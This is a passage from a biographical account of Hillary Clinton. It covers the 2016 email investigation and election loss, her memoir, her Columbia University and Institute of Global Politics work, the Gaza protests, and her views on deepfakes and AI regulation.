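James Comey, the FBI's director, announced his findings on 5 July 2016. The FBI usually leaves such announcements to prosecutors, and Comey began by warning that this would be "an unusual statement" (*Statement by FBI Director James B. Comey*, 2016). ABA Journal's *FBI recommends no charges for Hillary Clinton after completing email probe* explains that his agents had sent any doubtful email to the agency that owned the information, and that agency judged whether it had been classified at the time. They found that 110 emails in 52 chains contained information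 that was classified at the time. According to Roll Call's *FBI Will Not Recommend Charges Against Clinton* (2016), eight chains contained top secret information and 36 contained secret information. The other eight contained confidential information, the lowest level.

Comey said Clinton and her staff had been "extremely careless". He found no clear evidence that they had meant to break the law and recommended no charges. The Justice Department closed the case the next day. The 110 emails were fewer than four in every thousand that she had handed over, but they disproved what she had told reporters in 2015.

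On 28 October, eleven days before the election, Comey wrote to Congress that the FBI had found more emails that might be relevant. They were on a laptop that agents had seized in an unrelated case involving the husband of one of Clinton's aides. On 6 November he wrote again that the new emails had not changed his conclusion. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2018 that Comey had departed from the department's norms in July and October, though not because of political bias.

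The State Department completed its own security review in September 2019, under Trump. It held 38 current or former officials responsible for 91 violations and could not assign responsibility for another 497. The reviewers thought the private server had increased the risk of exposing classified information, but they found "no persuasive evidence" that officials had deliberately mishandled it on a large scale.

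### The Electoral College in 2016

Clinton won about 65.9 million votes on 8 November and Trump about 63 million, giving her a lead of more than 2.8 million votes, or 2.1 percentage points. But the 538 electors of the Electoral College formally choose the president, and a candidate needs 270 of them to win. Every state except Maine and Nebraska gives all its electors to the candidate who wins the state, however narrowly. Based on the state results, Trump had 306 electors and Clinton 232.

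She won California by about 4.3 million votes, more than her entire national lead, but those extra votes brought her no extra electors. Trump won three states by very little:

| State | Electors | Trump's lead in votes | Lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 16 | 10,704 | 0.2 |
| Pennsylvania | 20 | 44,292 | 0.7 |
| Wisconsin | 10 | 22,748 | 0.8 |
| All three | 46 | 77,744 | 0.6 |

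With all 46 of these electors, Clinton would have won by 278 to 260. She needed all three states, because losing even Wisconsin, which had the fewest electors of the three, would have left her with only 268. She would have become president if about 38,900 Trump voters, in the right numbers across the three states, had chosen her instead.

When the electors met in December, five of Clinton's and two of Trump's voted for other people, so the official count was 304 for Trump and 227 for Clinton.

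The result surprised almost everyone, including Trump's own pollsters. *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2017), the polling profession's review of its performance, found that the national polls, which gave Clinton a lead of about three points, had been fairly accurate. Polls in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin had also put her ahead, but many of them had interviewed too many college graduates, who tended to prefer her, without correcting for it.

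### Her explanation of the defeat

*What Happened*, Clinton's memoir of the 2016 campaign, came out on 12 September 2017 and sold 300,000 copies in its first week. She writes that she made plenty of mistakes and that they were "mine and mine alone". She calls her handling of her email dumb and regrets the paid speeches to banks. She also regrets placing half of Trump's supporters in a "basket of deplorables" and saying that she would put coal miners out of business, a remark she made while talking about finding them new work.

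Clinton also blames Comey, the Russian president Vladimir Putin, the news media, sexism, white resentment and laws that made voting harder. She thinks Sanders's attacks did her lasting damage. Her central claim is that she would have won without Comey's letter of 28 October.

*The Hillary Hypotheses*, a 2019 paper by the political scientists Lewis-Beck and Quinlan, tested her explanations against a large academic survey that had questioned the same voters before and after the election. It found that the data supported her more often than not. For example, 87 per cent of Democrats voted for her, about the same share as Al Gore won in 2000, although critics had accused her of losing her party's base. She also won 77 per cent of those who had backed Sanders in the primaries.

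She also denies in the book that she neglected the Midwest. In the survey, 32 per cent of voters there said that the Democrats had contacted them, against 26 per cent elsewhere. But a regional average cannot show whether she did enough in Wisconsin, which she did not visit during the general election campaign.

### Did the October letter decide it?

Lewis-Beck and Quinlan found little evidence for her central claim. Princeton Election Consortium's *The Comey effect* instead examined when opinion shifted, combining polls to estimate Clinton's lead day by day. Opinion hardly moved in the days after the government announced higher health insurance premiums, another possible cause of her decline, but it swung four points towards Trump around the time of Comey's letter.

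The polling profession's review was more doubtful. According to WGBH's *Pollsters Find At Best Mixed Evidence Comey Letter Swayed Election* (2017), the review found that her support might have begun to fall as early as 22 October, six days before the letter. Salon (2017) reported that the review also found that her lead slipped after the letter and soon recovered. The New York Times analysis *A 2016 Review* reached a similar view from 16 national polls that began on or after 23 October and finished before the letter. None showed the six-point lead that many people believed she had at the time.

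Hot Air's *Pollster probe Comey didn't cost Hillary election* (2017) reports that the forecaster Nate Silver thought the letter had only a small effect, but that Clinton would probably have won without it. He argued that the result was so close that a change of less than one point in the margin in each of the three states would have reversed it. Neither polls nor academic surveys can reliably measure a change that small.

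Late deciders hurt her. Kennedy and colleagues report that about 13 per cent of voters in Wisconsin, Florida and Pennsylvania made up their minds in the final week. These voters preferred Trump by nearly 30 points in Wisconsin and by 17 in the other two states. Some may have been reacting to the letter, while others may have been Republicans who disliked Trump but came back to their party at the end, as often happens. The letter may well have changed the result, but Clinton says it did with more confidence than the evidence allows.

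### News coverage and Russian interference

Clinton has better evidence for her complaint that journalists gave too much attention to her emails. The researchers Duncan Watts and David Rothschild counted front-page articles in the New York Times for the Columbia Journalism Review. In six days after the October letter, the newspaper ran as many articles about her emails as it ran about all policy issues in the 69 days before the election. Thomas Patterson of Harvard found that controversies took up 19 per cent of her coverage during the general election campaign and 15 per cent of Trump's. These counts do not measure how many votes the coverage changed. An FBI investigation of a presidential candidate was also a legitimate story, and it arose from her own decision to use the server.

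Official investigations have confirmed the Russian interference she describes. American intelligence agencies concluded in January 2017 that Putin had ordered a campaign to damage her, although they did not estimate its effect on the vote. In 2019 the special counsel Robert Mueller described two operations. A company in St Petersburg, the Internet Research Agency, ran social media accounts that posed as American. Russian military intelligence stole emails from Democratic Party organisations and from John Podesta, the chairman of Clinton's campaign, and released them through WikiLeaks and other outlets. Mueller did not establish that the Trump campaign had conspired with the Russian government.

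The Russian social media operation probably had little influence on voters, at least on Twitter. In a 2023 study in *Nature Communications*, Gregory Eady and colleagues compared repeated survey answers from about 1,500 Americans during the campaign with the posts that had appeared in their Twitter feeds. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to Russian accounts. Most of the exposure was among people who identified strongly as Republicans, and so were likely to vote for Trump anyway. The researchers found no meaningful link between seeing the Russian accounts' posts and changes in attitudes or votes.

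Their study did not cover Facebook or the stolen emails, and the emails probably mattered more. The first release, just before the Democratic convention, showed party staff favouring Clinton over Sanders and forced the party's chairwoman to resign. The Podesta emails, which included extracts from Clinton's speeches to banks, then led to a month of news stories before the election. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a scholar of political communication, argued in 2018 that the stolen material had probably changed the result through its effect on news coverage. This is plausible, but she could not separate that effect from the effects of other events in October.

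### How critics read the book

Reviewers disagreed mainly about whether Clinton had faced her own part in the defeat. Thomas Frank, writing in the Guardian, thought she was trying to explain the loss away. Sarah Jones of the New Republic complained that Clinton gave more space to how she coped afterwards than to her campaign's decisions in the Midwest.

Ezra Klein of Vox found in the book a long defence of working patiently within the political system at a time when both parties had lost interest in that approach. Bernstein (2017) suggested in *The Case Against Clinton Has Two Big Flaws* that she had done slightly better in the national vote than a Democrat should have expected that year, and had lost because of a "flukish" distribution of votes across the states. He may be right about the national vote. But winning the right states was part of her job as a candidate, and both campaigns knew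 how the Electoral College worked, just as the Clinton and Obama campaigns had known the delegate rules in 2008.

### The passage on artificial intelligence

The memoir also includes a short passage on artificial intelligence, written in 2017, five years before the release of ChatGPT. Clinton cites warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking that the technology could one day threaten human existence. She writes that she came away from each campaign visit to Silicon Valley more alarmed, and that her staff feared she would start talking about "the rise of the robots" at a public meeting in Iowa. "Maybe I should have," she adds. She proposes no particular law, arguing only that policymakers should keep up with technology instead of always catching up. Manning notes in *Hillary Clinton Says She Should Have Addressed 'Rise of the Robots'* that she was also worried about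 automation.

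## Columbia University and public work since 2023

Columbia University announced on 5 January 2023 that it was hiring Clinton, who had held no government office for almost ten years. On 1 February she became a professor of practice at its School of International and Public Affairs (SIPA), a title universities give to people they appoint for professional experience rather than academic research. She also became a presidential fellow at Columbia World Projects, which brings researchers together with governments and charities to work on practical problems. She had last held a university teaching job in the 1970s, at the Arkansas law school.

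Lee Bollinger, then Columbia's president, wrote that Clinton would work with SIPA's dean, Keren Yarhi-Milo, on global politics and on supporting women leaders in that field. At Columbia World Projects she would help with programmes on renewing democracy and on involving women and young people. She chairs the faculty advisory board of the Institute of Global Politics (IGP), which opened at SIPA in 2023. The institute's *Our Team* page now lists her as Professor of International and Public Affairs, without the words "of practice".

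When Clinton joined Columbia, she was already chancellor of Queen's University Belfast. She had taken that post in January 2020, originally for five years, and was the first woman to hold it. The chancellor confers degrees and represents the university abroad, while a vice-chancellor runs it. Clinton had supported the Northern Ireland peace process since visiting Belfast as First Lady in 1995. In April 2023 she hosted a conference at Queen's to mark the 25th anniversary of the Good Friday Agreement, which had largely ended three decades of violence.

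### Inside the Situation Room

In the autumn of 2023 Clinton and Yarhi-Milo began teaching a course on how leaders make foreign policy decisions, especially in a crisis. They named it "Inside the Situation Room", after the secure rooms in the White House where presidents meet their security advisers. More than 300 students took it that term.

Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who studies how leaders judge their opponents, supplied much of the theory. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), she compared how politicians and intelligence agencies assessed Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. The agencies mostly counted weapons, while the politicians relied on vivid personal impressions, often from meeting the other side's leaders. In *Who Fights for Reputation* (2018), she argued that presidents who care a great deal about how others see them are more willing to use force to look resolute. Bill Clinton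 was one of the presidents she studied.

The cases in the course included the search for Osama bin Laden, the "red line" over Syria's chemical weapons and the negotiations with Iran. Clinton could describe some of the decisions involved firsthand.

The bin Laden case shows what a participant can add. In the spring of 2011 the CIA had traced one of his couriers to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, but nobody had a clear picture of bin Laden himself. Officials' estimates of the probability that he was there ranged from about 40 to 95 per cent. Obama later said he had treated it as an even chance. Clinton supported a raid, Biden advised waiting, and Gates initially preferred an air strike. Students can use the case to ask what such percentages mean when they rest on the same evidence, and how a president should act when advisers disagree about them.

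Clinton was less involved in the decision on Syria. In 2012 she had wanted to arm some of the rebels, and Obama had refused. That August he warned that the use of chemical weapons would cross a red line. When the Syrian government killed hundreds of people with nerve gas a year later, she had already left office. Obama asked Congress to approve an attack and then accepted a Russian proposal to remove Syria's chemical stockpile instead. Political scientists still disagree about whether his retreat damaged American credibility, so the case is a natural test of Yarhi-Milo's work on reputation.

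Officials tend to remember their own advice as better than it was, and students may hesitate to challenge a famous official who is also their professor. Clinton shares the course with a scholar who studies these errors of judgement, which is a sensible safeguard. Her career also offers less comfortable material than the bin Laden raid, notably her vote on Iraq.

The two women taught the course again in 2024. They also edited a book based on it, *Inside the Situation Room: The Theory and Practice of Crisis Decision-Making*, which Oxford University Press published in 2025. Its chapters are by scholars and former officials.

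### Protests over Gaza

The war in Gaza began during the course's first term. Hamas, the Islamist group that governed the territory, attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and Israel responded with a bombing campaign and an invasion. Later that month a conservative group sent a truck to Columbia with a screen showing the names and faces of students it called antisemites. The group had chosen them for their links to student organisations that had blamed Israel for the violence.

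On 1 November about 30 students walked out of Clinton's class and joined a protest in the building. They said some of the photographs on the truck had come from a SIPA website that only members of the school could use. They wanted legal help and a promise that the school would protect them. That month Columbia set up a group to support students exposed in this way. The walkout was therefore mainly a complaint about the school, though Clinton's views on the war soon drew criticism too.

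She set those views out in *The Atlantic* two weeks later. She argued that a full ceasefire would leave Hamas in power and free to rearm, and pointed out that the group had broken earlier truces, including the one she helped arrange in November 2012. She supported shorter pauses to let in aid. She also criticised Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, and said Israel needed a new strategy and new leaders. Her critics at Columbia thought this was far too little as the Palestinian death toll rose into the tens of thousands. In February 2024 protesters interrupted her at a Columbia event on sexual violence in war.

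Clinton gave her best-known reply on the television programme *Morning Joe* on 9 May 2024, nine days after police cleared protesters from a building at Columbia. She said many of the young people she had talked to knew little about the history of the Middle East. As an example, she said the Palestinians would have had a state by then if Yasser Arafat, their leader, had accepted the offer her husband made in 2000.

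Her account has long been disputed, and a student could know this history well and still disagree with it. Bill Clinton and his chief negotiator, Dennis Ross, have always put most of the blame on Arafat. Robert Malley, who was also on the American team, and the Palestinian scholar Hussein Agha wrote in 2001 that Israeli and American mistakes had contributed to the failure. The Israelis and Palestinians both answered Bill Clinton's final proposals with reservations, and he had less than a month left in office.

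In December 2025, at a New York conference organised by the newspaper *Israel Hayom*, she blamed what she saw as her students' ignorance on their getting news from short videos on TikTok and other platforms. She said some of the videos were invented. False videos of the war did circulate widely, but so did a great deal of genuine footage of dead and injured civilians. Her explanation gave too little attention to the possibility that students had seen accurate footage and drawn their own conclusions.

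### The Institute of Global Politics

Yarhi-Milo and Clinton launched the IGP in the autumn of 2023 to connect SIPA's research with policymakers. The institute appoints fellows, holds public events and private meetings, and publishes reports.

According to the Institute of Global Politics, Clinton's board helps set the institute's policy agenda, helps choose its Distinguished Fellows and advises on programmes. Daniel Benaim, the executive director, leads the staff, and Jack Lew, a former Treasury secretary, is the faculty policy director. Both men have worked for Clinton before. Benaim served on her policy planning staff at the State Department. Lew worked with her on health care in the 1990s and was later the deputy she put in charge of the department's finances.

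Columbia SIPA lists other board members with different backgrounds, including the economist Joseph Stiglitz, the diplomat Victoria Nuland and Richard Clarida, who worked in George W. Bush's Treasury. But most of the former political appointees on the board served Democratic presidents, so the choice of fellows is one of the few ways the institute can show that it wants to hear from Republicans.

Its most striking attempt came in February 2025, when Mike Pompeo, Secretary of State in Trump's first term, became a fellow. He joined the IGP, according to Columbia SIPA's *Columbia Hires Mike Pompeo, Trump’s Former Secretary of State, to Teach Diplomacy*. As a congressman, he had accused Clinton of misleading the public about Benghazi. Students could now hear from both Pompeo, who had helped take the United States out of the nuclear agreement with Iran, and Clinton, who had sent the first American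 negotiators to Oman.

The IGP has three main initiatives, on American democracy, women, and technology and democracy. Professors lead them, and donors fund them. The Women's Initiative builds most directly on Clinton's earlier career. Its leaders are Jennifer Klein, who ran the White House Gender Policy Council under Biden, and Rachel Vogelstein, a lawyer who worked on women's issues in Clinton's State Department. In 2025, the initiative marked 30 years since the Beijing conference with a report on what governments should do next for women's rights.

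Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, and Camille François, a researcher on online manipulation, lead the IGP's Technology and Democracy Initiative. Through the initiative, the IGP helped to develop ROOST, a non-profit organisation that makes free safety software for websites, including tools for finding images of child sexual abuse. Large companies usually build such tools for themselves and keep them private, so small ones either buy them or do without. François and her partners launched ROOST in Paris in February 2025 with $27 million from donors, and its early supporters included Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox. François and her colleagues deserve more of the credit for ROOST than Clinton does.

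### Smart power and party politics

Clinton continued to campaign for Democrats while she taught. In August 2024 she spoke at the party's convention in support of Kamala Harris, the second woman to win a major party's presidential nomination, who, like Clinton, lost to Trump. She published a book of essays, *Something Lost, Something Gained*, in September 2024. In January 2025 Biden awarded her the Presidential Medal of Freedom, the country's highest civilian honour.

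Her fullest statement on foreign policy in this period was an article in the New York Times on 28 March 2025. Senior members of Trump's government had discussed an attack on Yemen in a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging service, and had added a journalist by mistake. Clinton used the episode to condemn what she called "dumb power", the reverse of the smart power she had promised as Secretary of State. She argued that Trump was wasting American strength by closing diplomatic posts, cutting foreign aid and firing experts while his officials talked tough.

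Republicans brought up her private email server. The comparison is fair in that both cases involved careless handling of secrets, but the officials on Signal were sharing the timing of an attack that had not yet begun. Her larger argument was about budgets and staff, and her record at the State Department supported it.

### Deepfakes and elections

Clinton has been a frequent subject of deepfakes, which are videos, images or recordings made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. In 2023, for example, people shared a fake video in which she appeared to endorse Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, for president.

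On 28 March 2024 she spoke at Columbia at a conference on AI and that year's elections around the world. The IGP held it with Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology programme. Election officials and people from technology companies also spoke. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, she said forgers were practising on her because so much footage of her already existed. She called the technology a "totally different type of threat" from earlier ones. In 2016, Russian agents posing as Americans online had needed people to write their posts and had mostly used real pictures.

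The 2024 elections did not bear out the worst fears about AI. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 political deepfakes from that year for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which is also at Columbia. They found that half were not meant to deceive anyone. Some were satire, and some candidates had used AI openly, for instance to translate their speeches. Most of the deceptive examples would have been cheap to produce without AI. The study suggests that AI added little deception in 2024, but it did not measure effects on votes, and the tools have become much better since.

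Clinton's main remedy has been to make platforms responsible for what they carry. In a CNN interview in October 2024, she called for the repeal of Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. If companies did not monitor content, she said, "we lose total control". Conservatives took this as a wish to control speech. She was talking about child abuse images and threats of violence as well as false information, but her wording helped their argument.

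Repeal would also be a clumsy remedy for political deepfakes. The First Amendment protects many false statements about politics, so there would often be no grounds to sue. Companies afraid of lawsuits might still remove lawful posts in large numbers, because checking each one would cost more. In her 2010 speech on internet freedom, Clinton worried mainly about governments that blocked speech, and she has not fully explained how her newer proposal would avoid encouraging companies to block lawful speech.

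### Jobs and the rules for AI

She had raised the effect of AI on work well before most politicians. In 2017, the year she published her warning about AI in *What Happened*, she asked in a radio interview what would happen to the millions of people who drive lorries, taxis and delivery vans once cars could drive themselves. "We are totally unprepared for that," Becker's Hospital Review quoted her as saying. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities.

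Clinton has been better at describing this problem than at solving it. Before the 2016 campaign, she considered paying every American a yearly dividend from shared national resources, as Alaska does from its oil. This would have given people some income that did not depend on a job. She dropped the idea because she could not make the figures add up.

Clinton has favoured agreements between governments on the wider risks of AI. She belongs to the Aspen Ministers Forum, a group of former foreign ministers. Soon after the United Nations set up an advisory body on AI in October 2023, the forum welcomed it and offered to brief the UN, the European Union, the African Union and its members' governments. In a statement quoted by The Blaze, the forum said that the risks of AI should not become "political nor geopolitical footballs".

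Three years later, she was still pressing for action when she spoke on 30 November 2026 at the annual meeting of the chamber of commerce in Little Rock, where she had once practised law. Platt (2026) reported in *US is not ‘stepping up to the plate’ on AI guardrails* that Clinton complained the country was failing to put limits on AI.

The usual answer is that such limits would help China, an argument Trump made in September 2026. According to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no details, and he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warnings about AI. Later that month Jodey Arrington, a Republican congressman from Texas, told a festival audience that the United States should err on the side of innovation. Foxhall and Dey (2026) reported in *U.S. should err on the side of AI innovation, U.S. Rep. says* that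 a former chief executive of the jobs website Indeed replied by calling the need to beat China a false argument.

Arrington's worry about rules that bind only American companies is reasonable. An international agreement of the kind the Aspen ministers wanted would address it in principle, since Chinese companies would have to accept the same limits. But governments would need a way to check compliance. Clinton knows this difficulty from Iran, where the nuclear agreement depended on inspectors who could visit known sites and measure uranium. AI developers can copy a model in minutes and train a new one in an ordinary-looking data centre, although the largest centres and their chips are hard to hide.

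Other critics think that regulation would mainly benefit the biggest companies. In *Hillary Clinton Explains AI Dangers, and I Am Persuaded Now*, a sarcastic column on a conservative website, Strom (2026) accused Clinton and the investor Reid Hoffman of doing the bidding of two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. He thinks these companies want rules that would shut out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Strom quoted nothing from Clinton, so his column is poor evidence of her position. But his economic point is sound, because small companies and volunteer groups often cannot pay for the tests and lawyers that a large company can easily afford.

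In February 2024 the IGP and Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, brought about 40 researchers and engineers to Columbia to discuss open AI. The paper that followed treated openness as a matter of degree. A developer might release a model's weights, the numbers set during training, but keep the training data secret, or publish the code but restrict its use. Lawmakers who followed this approach could set different rules for different kinds of release. Clinton has not said publicly which rules she would choose.
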